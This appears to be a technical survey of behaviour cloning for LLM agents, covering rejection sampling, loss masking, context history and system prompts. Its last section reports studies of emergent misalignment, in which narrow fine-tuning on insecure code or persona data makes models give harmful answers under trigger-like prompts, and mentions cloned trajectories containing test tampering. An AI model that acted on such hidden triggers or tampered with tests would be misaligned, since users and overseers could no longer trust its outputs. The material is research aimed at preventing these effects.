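More attempts per task produce more successes, but mostly on tasks the teacher finds easy. Suppose a teacher solves one task 90% of the time and another 10%. Four attempts at each give, on average, 3.6 successes on the first and 0.4 on the second, and further attempts leave the ratio at nine to one. Keeping at most one success per task lowers the ratio to about three to one after four attempts, and after twelve the hard task has a 72% chance of being in the training set.

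*SWE-Master* (2026) used two teachers to make 3 to 12 attempts at each issue. The success rate fell as attempts grew longer, and most successes took 20 to 60 turns. Rejection sampling therefore gives the learner few examples of the long repairs that will be hardest for it.

*From Patches to Trajectories* tested whether extra attempts could make up for this. The 32-billion-parameter learner scored 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on trajectories from ordinary rejection sampling, and 42.4% when trained on an equal number built with help from the known fix. Adding the rest of the trajectories built this way, largely from tasks that the unaided teacher had failed, raised the score to 50.4%. Spending the same computing time on four times as many ordinary attempts did not close the gap. Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding hard tasks rather than from tidier demonstrations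 of easy ones. The better demonstrations also made the learner's own attempts about 10% shorter on tasks it solved, with about 20% fewer repeated file views.

The most successful teacher may not be the best one to copy. In the same project, GLM-5 solved at least 35.3% of the training tasks and Qwen3-Coder-480B only 29.8%. At both sizes of learner, those trained on GLM-5's successes scored 1.2 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than those trained on Qwen3-Coder-480B's. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks, they scored between 2 and 3 points higher. With one attempt per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

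A model can also generate its own demonstrations. Pan and colleagues sampled six attempts per task from their fine-tuned model and trained it on the results, but this did not help. Training a model on its own attempts worked better in a harness that leads the model through fixed stages, where it raised success on SWE-bench Lite to as much as 19.7%.

The harness used to record the demonstrations also affects what they contain. Tao and colleagues made theirs correct small errors in the teacher's tool calls, such as a request for lines beyond the end of a file. They also removed a task-tracking tool that the teacher kept misusing. Each change shortened the average attempt by three or four turns. A learner trained on these records has only seen a harness that corrects small tool-call errors, so it will probably do worse in one that doesn't.

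### Should the learner predict observations?

Most developers mask observations and train on actions alone, since the finished agent never has to write an observation. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, add that observations are feedback from the environment, not the agent's behaviour, so training on them risks overfitting to fixed text. Observations are also long, and can make up nearly half of the loss if every token has equal weight.

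But the same network predicts both kinds of token, so learning what a command returns may change how the model chooses commands. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this with a method they call ActObs. Its loss is

L = − [Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(observation tokens)] / (N_A + λN_O)

where N_A and N_O are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual loss, and ActObs sets it to 1. The instruction stays masked in both cases. The experiment used 50,000 terminal trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, with observations making up about 45% of the tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass over the data. Only the mask differed.

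Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with no loss on observations. A further control trained for one pass on observations alone, then one pass on actions alone. The models made 16 attempts at each of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The results below are percentages. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

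| Model and loss | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@16 after SFT | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning | Pass@16 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4B, ActObs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 4B, observations, then actions | 4.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8B, ActObs | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| 8B, observations, then actions | 8.3 | 24.7 | 11.9 | 23.6 |

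After SFT, the 4B models were nearly equal, while the 8B ActObs model was slightly behind. Reinforcement learning then helped the ActObs models more in most comparisons. The 4B ActObs model ended up ahead on both measures, while the 8B model was still less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts. The control had as much training on observations but showed no such advantage, so the two kinds of target apparently have to be learned together.

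The 8B model's 3.4-point lead at pass@16 comes from solving 24 tasks instead of 21. The published error margins account for randomness in the test attempts but not in training, so a three-task lead is weak evidence. A second test, on 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data, gives stronger evidence. The 4B ActObs model scored slightly lower than its action-only counterpart before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it reached 13.9% at pass@1, against 9.7% for the action-only model.

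Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to action-only training's neglect of predicting observations. They compared the directions in which the action loss and the observation loss would move the weights. At first the two largely agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Within 20 training steps the similarity had fallen to about zero. From then on, learning the expert's actions no longer helped the model predict their results, and the action-only model ended up worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before fine-tuning.

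They link this to how much the policy's actions still vary after training. After reinforcement learning, both 8B models were about equally certain of the first tokens of a command, but the ActObs model was less certain of the later ones, which often hold options and file paths. An agent that varies these details is more likely to find a working command in 16 attempts. Raising the randomness of the action-only model's sampling to match the ActObs model's overall level did not produce the benefit, so where the variation occurs seems to matter. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that better prediction of observations caused the variation. Pairing actions with observations from other trajectories cut pass@1 after SFT from 7.9% to 3.7%, which fits the explanation, but replacing real observations with unrelated system logs left it at 7.9%.

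In the 8B model, raising the weight λ from 0 to 1 lowered pass@1 after reinforcement learning from 12.3% to 11.0% and raised pass@8 from 21.0% to 23.6%. For a cloned agent that gets one attempt and no reinforcement learning, these results give little reason to change the usual mask.

### Evidence scattered over many turns

Su and colleagues raise a different objection to action-only training. They argue that it does little to teach the model to connect evidence from distant turns. A research agent may find one clue at turn 3 and another at turn 20, and have to combine them in its answer. But in a trajectory of k turns, k − 1 terms of the loss concern the choice of the next tool call, which often depends mainly on the latest result, and only the final term concerns the answer.

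In a transformer, the answer's tokens can attend directly to an early observation. It is therefore too strong to claim, as they do, that the learning signal from the answer must pass back through a long chain of intermediate turns to reach that observation. A better argument is that the answer is a small part of the loss, and that the expert's later reasoning has often already restated the evidence, so the learner can copy it from recent text.

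Their remedy, called ACC, changes the context as well as the target. It combines the question with the documents, files or tables that the agent consulted, shuffled and sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones, and trains the model to reason its way to the answer without tools. Su and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,802 trajectories converted this way. Its score rose from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, which tests keeping track of references through long conversations, and from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a long description of a network. Both tests measure reading rather than acting. The gains are also relative to the untuned model, so they don't show how much ordinary cloning on the same trajectories would have achieved.

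### Masking a mistake but keeping its consequences

Suppose that in the calendar repair the expert first tries to open `date.py`, gets the message that no such file exists, and then opens `dates.py`. Training on the whole record teaches the learner both the mistake and the recovery. Deleting the mistake also removes the recovery, because the learner never sees an error message followed by a sensible response. Developers can instead leave the faulty turn and its error message in the context and set the mask to 0 on that turn. The learner is then trained to open `dates.py` after the error, but isn't trained to make the mistake. The mask doesn't make the mistake less likely than it was before training, because tokens without loss aren't penalised.

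The difficult part is deciding which turns are faulty. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training a large agent model, masks every turn that triggers an error during tool execution. *OriGent* masks incomplete responses, tool errors reported by the harness, and turns with either no reasoning or more than 8,192 tokens of reasoning. But it keeps the loss on turns that cause a compiler or simulation failure, so that the model learns to diagnose such failures. Tao and colleagues similarly leave errors unmasked when they arise from reproducing a bug or running the tests. This makes sense because a careful engineer often wants to see a test fail before changing anything.

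Other developers select turns by whether they helped with the task. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) train a web-search agent that can compress its own memory, and mask turns where the teacher compressed too early or after it had already found the answer. In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train agents that improve an image through repeated edits. They train only on edits that made the image better, but keep the failed edits in the context because these still inform later choices.

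The measured benefits are modest. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, masking errors raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.2% to 42.2% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4% to 52.6%. *From Patches to Trajectories* applied the method to its own rejection-sampled data in eight comparisons and found gains of between 0 and 1.0 points, though no single comparison is convincing on its own.

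Chen and colleagues tested masking on trajectories in which a weaker agent acts and a stronger model steps in to correct it. The average reward over three simulated environments was 0.672 with the mask and 0.665 without it. The mask raised the reward from 0.576 to 0.660 on unfamiliar science tasks but lowered it from 0.816 to 0.716 on familiar household tasks. They suggest that wrong actions do less harm in the household tasks, so a model also trained on mistakes can explore more freely.

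Slinko and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with the alternatives. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as a critic to label each step, at a cost of $660 for 5,000 trajectories, and masked the steps labelled harmful. They trained all the learners below from the same starting model and tested each seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks resolved (%) | Pass@7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
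| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, every step | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 successes only | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2 | 45.8 |
| Both, with harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Masking the harmful steps in failed runs worked better than discarding those runs, and training on everything worked worst. Masking scored 1.3 points higher than training on successes alone, but models trained identically except for their random seeds score about 1.1 points apart on average, so this is weak evidence that masking helps. Pass@7 didn't change, which suggests that the learner became more consistent without solving a wider range of tasks.

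The 2.8-point drop in the last row is a reason to be wary of the critic. Compared with human labels on 444 steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. In a successful attempt, a step that looks like a detour may be the one that revealed the fault, so masking it removes a good example. That alone hardly seems enough to explain the drop, though, because the critic had flagged only about 4% of the steps in successful attempts.

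### Which tokens to train on

| Tokens | Usual choice | Reason to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definitions | Mask | Little reason; ActObs masks them too |
| Reasoning before an action | Train | It is missing or runs on too long, or it relies on facts the context has not yet revealed |
| Commands and tool calls | Train | The harness rejected the call as malformed |
| Commands that lead to a failing test or compiler error | Train | The attempt failed and a reliable critic judged the step harmful |
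| Observations | Mask | Reinforcement learning will follow, and success over several attempts matters more than on one |
| Actions in failed attempts | Leave out the whole attempt | Successes are scarce, and a critic can mask the harmful steps |

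## Choosing how much history the model sees

The same demonstrations can teach different policies, depending on how much history the model sees before each action. If the history is too short, it leaves out information the expert used to choose between actions, and the model has to guess. An overly long history takes more compute at every step, and most of it may no longer be relevant.

### One screen, two correct actions

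Suppose the task is to save a document and close the editor. The editor doesn't show whether the latest changes are saved, and it closes without a warning. The expert saves with a keyboard shortcut, which leaves the screen unchanged, and then closes the window. Each demonstration therefore provides two training examples with the same screenshot, one with saving as the target and one with closing.

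A learner that receives only the current screenshot can't tell the two situations apart. It minimises its loss by giving each action a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on each. In use, it closes the editor immediately in half of its attempts and loses the work. In a quarter, it saves once and then closes, as the expert did, and in the rest it saves two or more times before closing. It averages one save per attempt, the same as the expert. Always taking the most probable action would be no safer, because the slightest imbalance in the learned probabilities would make the agent either close without saving every time or keep saving forever.

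Adding the previous action to the context removes the ambiguity. The expert always saved after an edit and closed after a save, so the ideal learner copies both choices with no loss. The previous screenshot would also help, but less directly. If it is identical to the current one, the learner would have to infer that the last action was a save because it changed nothing visible.

History can also do harm, because repeating the last action may be easier to learn than choosing an action based on the current screen. A later section covers this problem.

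### What each form of history costs

Observations take up most of the agent's context. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, the software-repair harness. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the share for web-search agents is over 85% by the end of an attempt.

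An agent might use 1,000 tokens per turn: 840 for the observation, 100 for reasoning and 60 for the command. At its 50th turn, there are 49 earlier turns to keep or discard.

| What the context keeps | Tokens of history | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 49,000 | Nothing, until the context window is full |
| The last 10 turns | 10,000 | Anything older, including what the agent has already tried |
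| Past commands only | 2,900 | What the commands returned, and why the agent ran them |
| Everything, with placeholders for output more than 10 turns old | 16,600 | Details of old files and pages, unless the agent can reopen them |
| A summary and the latest 10 to 31 turns | 10,000 to 31,000, plus the summary | Whatever the summary omits or gets wrong |
| Everything except earlier reasoning | 44,100 | Plans, rejected ideas and conclusions stated nowhere else |

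The placeholder is a short note such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", counted here as 10 tokens. The summary row uses the settings of Lindenbauer and colleagues, whose harness summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest 10 intact. Each summary also needs an extra model call. Removing the reasoning saves little in this example, but many reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before each command, and for them removing it may save the most.

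Harnesses can be more drastic. For the web-search tests in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the harness discarded all the model's earlier replies and tool results whenever they filled 30% of the context window.

A full history grows only at its end, so a server can reuse its computation for the earlier part. A sliding window shortens the context, but it changes the text just after the instruction at every turn, so the server must recompute everything after the instruction. The changing text also rules out training on a whole trajectory in a single pass.

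### A complete recipe

Screenshots make the problem worse, since one detailed image can cost 2,000 tokens. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, give a full recipe for an agent that operates a desktop computer through mouse clicks, key presses and shell commands. They began with 5,023 successful trajectories, 10.4 steps long on average, and made every step a separate training example. Each example follows these rules:

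1. Include the task instruction.
2. Include the current screenshot at up to about 2.1 million pixels, at a cost of 2,040 tokens.
3. Include the two screenshots before it at half the width and height, at 510 tokens each.
4. Replace every older screenshot with the sentence "This screenshot has been collapsed."
5. Keep the 30 most recent actions and drop any before them.
6. Discard the example if it is longer than 12,000 tokens.
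7. Set the loss mask to 1 on the final turn, including its reasoning, and to 0 on everything earlier.

The agent needs fine detail in the current screenshot to click on the right point, while older screenshots only have to show roughly what happened. Images take up at most 3,060 tokens, which leaves at least 8,940 for the text. The limit of 30 actions rarely applies, because nine in ten trajectories have 22 steps or fewer. The length limit matters more because it removed 5,351 of the 52,227 examples, probably mostly from late in long tasks, where the agent has the most to remember.

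On OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop tasks, cloning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 38.8% with mouse and keyboard alone to 46.0% with the shell as well. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 53.6%. The reinforcement learning stage used a different history, which kept the full text of only the latest three steps and a one-line note for each earlier action. Chen and colleagues compared different data, rewards and action formats but kept this history fixed, so their scores don't show whether three screenshots is the best number.

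### Screenshots and written history

The clearest evidence from retrained models comes from a phone agent. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) makes three comparisons, each between two agents that differed only in the history they saw. The developers explain that training costs ruled out a common baseline for all the settings, which implies that they trained each agent on the form of history it later used.

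Going from one screenshot to five raised the success rate by 1.1 points. Adding written summaries of earlier steps to the five screenshots raised it by 2.8 points, and adding the full reasoning and actions to those summaries raised it by 2.7. The three pairs have different baselines, so the gains can't be added together. The 1.1-point gain is also weak evidence by itself, since it would be fewer than two tasks on a test of 150, the size of the laboratory's main benchmark. vivo AI Lab suggests that an agent mainly needs to know how far it has got and what it has tried, and that this is hard to work out from pixels. The editor example supports this explanation, since a written record shows that the save happened, which a pair of identical screenshots only suggests.

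Changing how much history already-trained models see gives similar results. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks in 126 versions of a harness. When the models received a single screenshot, replacing the full written history with brief notes on past actions lowered every model's average score, by 6.7 to 24.5 points. When the models kept the full written history, going from five screenshots to ten changed the averages by less than 2 points in either direction.

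One model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, was tested more closely, with three runs of each setting. It scored 76.9% with one screenshot, 84.9% with three, and about 82.5% with four, five or ten. The best number of screenshots differed between runs, so the apparent peak at three may be noise, though the improvement over a single screenshot looks real. Which screenshots the harness keeps may also matter. Five that included the ninth and tenth most recent scored 85.4%, compared with 82.6% for the latest five, but scores varied by about that much between runs.

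Replacing the full text with notes lowered these models' performance by far more than the 2.7 points that separated vivo AI Lab's agents with and without full reasoning and actions. The tasks, models and notes differ, but training may also explain part of the gap, because vivo AI Lab's agents had learned to work with the history they received and Zhao and colleagues' models had not been trained on what their harness supplied.

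The right amount of history also seems to vary from step to step. In *HiconAgent*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model zero, one or two previous steps of phone and web tasks, without retraining it, and sampled eight responses for each history length. Different steps scored best with different lengths, and for some a shorter history was clearly better. Some of this variation would appear even if history made no difference, because which of three eight-sample averages is highest depends partly on chance. But it is plausible that some steps need more history than others. In one of their flight-booking examples, the agent must look back to an earlier step to enter the departure city, while pressing a visible "Continue" button needs no history.

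### Placeholders and summaries

A long search produces pages of text that the agent reads once and may never need again. Zhang and colleagues tested a harness that replaces every search result more than five turns old with a placeholder. The placeholder shows which tool the agent called and with what arguments. Error messages stay in full, and the agent can reopen any page it has already seen. They applied this only to models that had finished training, which ranged from 4 to 284 billion parameters.

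The effect ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3.5-35B improved most, from 62.9% to 74.6%, using a strong search engine. With a basic keyword search, the four models gained only 2.7 to 6.6 points, probably because the results often lacked the answer. For the four systems that already scored above 70%, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.8.

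Fairly good evidence suggests that placeholders help less as a model improves. This is partly because a model that scores 80% has fewer failures left to fix, but placeholders also eliminated a smaller share of the stronger models' failures: almost a third of Qwen3.5-35B's, a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and hardly any of GPT-OSS-120B's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models already ignore irrelevant text and are harmed more when the harness removes something useful. There is much less evidence that placeholders harm the best models. The largest loss, for GPT-OSS-120B on a set of questions called GAIA, appears to be five questions out of 103, and the same model gained 8 points on another benchmark.

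On BrowseComp-Plus, agents also made between 20 and 92 more tool calls per question with placeholders than without. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from extra searching, which the shorter context left room for. The extra calls also offset some of the computation saved by shortening the context.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared full history, placeholders and summaries on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, again changing only the context given to an already trained model. In four of five configurations, placeholders and summaries both cut the cost of a repair by between 41% and 57%. In the fifth, the model's attempts were too short to benefit much. The strongest model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, resolved 53.4% of tasks with the full history, 54.8% with placeholders and 53.8% with summaries, differences well within the margin of error. Summarising, the more sophisticated method,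 did not consistently or significantly outperform placeholders, and it cost more in four of the five configurations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was different. Without reasoning, it scored about 3 points higher with either shortened history. With reasoning, placeholders lowered its score from 40.4% to 36.4%, and summaries to 31.4%. Summaries may have done more damage because they also condensed the agent's own earlier writing, which placeholders left untouched.

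### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

A reasoning trace often contains the agent's plan and its reasons for rejecting other approaches. In the calendar repair, the agent might reason that `parse_date` fails on empty input and that a test expects no date in that case. The later edit shows only the conclusion. A harness that deletes the trace saves tokens, but the agent may have to redo the reasoning.

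MiniMax trained its M2 models on trajectories that alternate reasoning with tool calls, and recommends keeping all of the model's reasoning in the history. To test this, its developers deleted the earlier reasoning before each call to the finished model. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, keeping the reasoning gave consistent gains, which were largest in web research and software engineering. The developers say that without it, the model has to reconstruct its constraints and partial conclusions at every turn, and errors accumulate. They removed the reasoning only after training, from a model that had been trained with it, so the test doesn't show how well a model trained without it would do.

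Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, reached a similar conclusion with other models. They used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes several requests in a row and the model must call the right functions. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history raised the Qwen3 models' scores by about 2 to 5 points. Here too, the history was changed only at inference, not in training. They also found that packing the same conversation into one user message, instead of using the model's own chat template, lowered scores by 6 to 8 points.

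Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They gave eight models the multi-turn BFCL tasks under three conditions: with all reasoning kept, with reasoning deleted from every earlier user turn, and with reasoning deleted from only the first 40% of turns. Commands and results always stayed in the context, as did any reasoning since the latest user message. They ran each model three times in each condition. They did not retrain the models, so this is another change made only at inference time. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

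| Model | Reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted | First 40% of turns deleted | Cost of full deletion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 | +51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | +16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 | +1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 | −0.5 |
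| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −3.9 |

Deleting the reasoning wiped out Baichuan-M2's performance. In one task, it made four calls and finished correctly when its reasoning was kept, but changed directory and then stopped when the reasoning was deleted. The large losses were consistent across repeated runs. Model size doesn't explain them, since the three 32-billion-parameter models differ by more than 50 points. R1-Distill's improvement means little in practice, because it failed at least 95% of the tasks with or without the reasoning.

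Removing a model's earlier reasoning can make it do more work even if its success rate stays the same. Qwen3-8B completed one task in 6 calls with its earlier reasoning and in 410 without it. R1-Distill made the same call more than once in 17% of sessions when the harness kept all its reasoning, and in 66% when the harness deleted the reasoning from only the early turns.

For the Qwen3 models, these results conflict with the gains that Liu and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. The difference may come from the harnesses. If rearranging an unchanged history can move a score by 6 to 8 points, two studies with different prompts and message formats could easily disagree about an effect of 2 to 5 points.

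### Missing information, or an unfamiliar context

Two main explanations could account for why the same deletion ruins one model and hardly affects another. Baichuan-M2 may put information in its reasoning that it cannot recover from the commands and results. Or its training may always have included earlier reasoning, so it never learned to respond to a history without any. In that case, retraining it on such histories would repair most of the damage.

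Some of the results fit the second explanation. Qwen3's chat template deletes earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message, so the deletion condition gives the model roughly the context its developers intended. DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning, and R1-Distill, which learned from DeepSeek's R1, did slightly better without it. However, a mismatch should make Qwen3 do worse when a harness keeps earlier reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that it did better. The two GLM-Z1 models come from the same developer, yet one lost 16.5 points and the other 1.3. Li and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of losing information.

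Zhou and colleagues did change the training, although they used reinforcement learning rather than cloning. In one run, their 3-billion-parameter model generated responses from histories of zero, one or two steps, but they updated its weights using only the two-step histories. As training went on, its responses to the shorter histories became worse relative to its responses to the two-step ones. This is direct evidence that training on one length of history can weaken a model on others.

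Matching the training context to the test context does not always give the best results. Zhou and colleagues took a model trained on two full steps of history and removed the old screenshots after the sixth of its 36 layers. The share of steps on which it chose the recorded action fell from 52.3% to 47.3%. A model trained with the screenshots removed in the same way reached only 44.9%. Training on the full and reduced histories together, while pulling the two sets of predictions towards each other, gave 51.0%, and also varying the history length gave 52.4%. The full history seems to have helped the model learn what to extract from the reduced one.

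For reasoning traces, the decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same trajectories, one copy with earlier reasoning in its contexts and the other without. Each copy would then attempt the same tasks in both conditions. Suppose the success rates, in percent, were these invented figures:

| | Used with earlier reasoning | Used without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with earlier reasoning | 50 | 20 |
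| Trained without it | 40 | 45 |

Deleting part of the history lowers the first copy's score by 30 points. A model trained for the shorter context scores 45, so only 5 of those points reflect information that the task needed. The other 25 come from the mismatch between the context in training and the context in use. If the model trained for the shorter context had scored 22, missing information would explain nearly all of the loss. Studies that change the history only in use test just the first copy, so they can't separate these two causes.

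The current turn's reasoning would have to remain a training target in both copies, or the second copy would also get less practice at reasoning. In the recordings, an expert that could read its earlier reasoning may write "now the third step of the plan", which makes no sense to a learner that has never seen the plan. A fair test would therefore need a second set of demonstrations from an expert whose earlier reasoning was also deleted. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the differences exceed chance.

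### Building both contexts with the same code

The safest general rule is to build the context with the same code in training and in use. If a harness shows three screenshots, deletes old reasoning and truncates long outputs, every training example should go through the same steps in the same order. Writing separate code for training can easily introduce small differences, such as different placeholder text or a window that is one turn longer.

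MiniMax reproduces the model's context in two ways for reinforcement learning, and both would work equally well for cloning. When its developers can see how a harness manages context, they register those operations with the training system, which then rebuilds exactly what the model would have received. When they can't, they save the context from every request the harness sends and train on that. But if the expert used a different harness from the learner, the saved requests contain the expert's contexts, and a developer has to rebuild them with the learner's code.

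The rule can require a lot of computation, because it often means a separate example for every turn. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a way to avoid some of it. When several examples begin with the same text, the training software processes that text once, then processes the rest of each example separately. The result is mathematically the same as training on each example separately, and MiniMax reports that the method made training up to 40 times faster. The method helps less with a sliding window, because the contexts stop matching soon after the instruction.

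One good reason to break the rule is that an agent that has to work in several harnesses needs training examples from more than one of them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on about 300,000 steps, roughly 10% of which covered multiple harnesses. Its average score across the 126 harness versions rose from 63.2% to 68.3%, and it improved with every history option. They did not run a comparison without the multi-harness steps, so the gain may be due more to the other 90% of the data.

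Teams that deploy a model they can't retrain may also have good reason to change its history, as the savings from placeholders show, but they need to test the change on that particular model. Li and colleagues propose running 200 tasks with the earlier reasoning and 200 without it. With a margin of error of nearly 10 points, this test would detect a collapse like Baichuan-M2's but not a loss of 3 points. Developers can also change the context if they follow cloning with reinforcement learning, as in HybridCUA, because the model then practises in the new context. Some developers deliberately leave instructions out of the training context so that the model will follow them unprompted, which the next section discusses.

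Using the same code to build the history in training and in use guarantees only that its form is the same. Its contents will still differ, because the earlier actions are the expert's in training and the learner's own in use.

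## How instructions and system prompts change what is learned

An agent's context begins with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's instruction, which stay fixed while it works. The instruction differs from one task to the next, but a dataset recorded in one harness may use the same system prompt and tools in every trajectory. Cloning on such a dataset fits the expert's actions under that prompt and those tools, so the agent's behaviour under different ones depends on how the learner generalises. Some training methods exploit this by training with a prompt that the developer later removes.

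### Prompts outside the data

The learner's policy π(A | s, h) depends on the fixed text s and the history h. With enough data, training brings this policy close to the expert's, but only for values of s that occur in the data. Two policies that agree under the training prompt have the same loss, even if they disagree under every other prompt. Which one training produces depends on the pretrained model and on which prompts the network treats as similar.

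Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. The requested format resembled the code in the training data, though nothing in that data linked Python strings to bad intentions.

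A developer chooses the prompt for the expert, for the learner during training, and for the finished agent in use. There are three common ways to combine these choices.

| Design | Prompt while the expert acts | Prompt in training | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt throughout | Instruction present | Instruction present | Instruction present |
| Context distillation | Instruction present | Instruction removed | No instruction |
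| Inoculation prompting | Ordinary | Request for an unwanted trait added | Ordinary |

Using the same prompt in training and deployment relies least on generalisation, so it is the natural choice for an agent that will always run in one product.

Context distillation builds an instruction into the weights. Suppose a teacher repairs code under the instruction "reproduce the bug before you edit anything", and the developer deletes that sentence from the training examples. The learner's target is then

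π(A | h) = q(A | s, h)

where s is the deleted instruction and q gives the teacher's probabilities. The learner comes to reproduce bugs unprompted, which saves tokens and suits a rule that should always apply. It works badly for rules that vary between trajectories, such as whether to ask before deleting files, because without the instruction the learner can only guess which rule applies. The teacher's reasoning may also mention "the instructions above", and a learner trained on it will refer to instructions that it never received.

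### Asking for the trait you don't want

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that the expert did not have when acting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated requests, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, and trained again. When tested without that prompt, the new model never replied in Spanish.

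The method also works when every example shows both traits. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, a model trained with the same prompt almost always replied in English and still often used capitals.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the log-odds of a trait, log[P/(1 − P)], are the sum of a general term that always applies and a second term that applies only under the training prompt. If every example includes the prompt, each training step raises both terms equally. Suppose also that the trait's probability starts at 1% without the prompt, and that training continues until it reaches 99% with the prompt.

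| Training prompt | Trait with that prompt, before training | Trait without any prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| Unrelated to the trait | 1% | 50% |
| Asks for the trait | 90% | 3% |

When the prompt instructs the model to show the trait, the model already does so in most replies, so training corrects little, and only half of that correction goes to the general term. Tan and colleagues explain this similarly, saying that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its behaviour everywhere.

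Their experiments on emergent misalignment support this. They fine-tuned models on three narrow datasets, including insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the prompt, these models gave far fewer harmful answers than models trained normally on the same data. On the insecure-code data, a prompt that mentioned the code's subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention them did not. A meaningless trigger phrase also failed, so real models seem to benefit less from an unrelated prompt than the calculation suggests.

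The prompt suppresses only the behaviour it describes. Models trained under the "malicious" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. Someone cloning an agent from trajectories that contain test tampering would therefore need a prompt that describes tampering, because a general prompt about bad character might not suppress it.

### How the trait comes back

An inoculated model has learned the trait under one prompt, and other prompts can elicit it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still elicit harmful answers from models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt.

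Dubiński and colleagues measured this more fully, using a dataset of 90 innocuous answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler as its name in 31% of replies when the question used the same distinctive formatting as the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of replies. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, so the prompt had become a stronger trigger than the formatting had been.

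Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt also revived the trait. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in 90% of replies, although the models differed only in their random training seed. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very close variants revived the trait. It is hard to tell beforehand whether loosely similar prompts will revive a trait that a developer has inoculated against.

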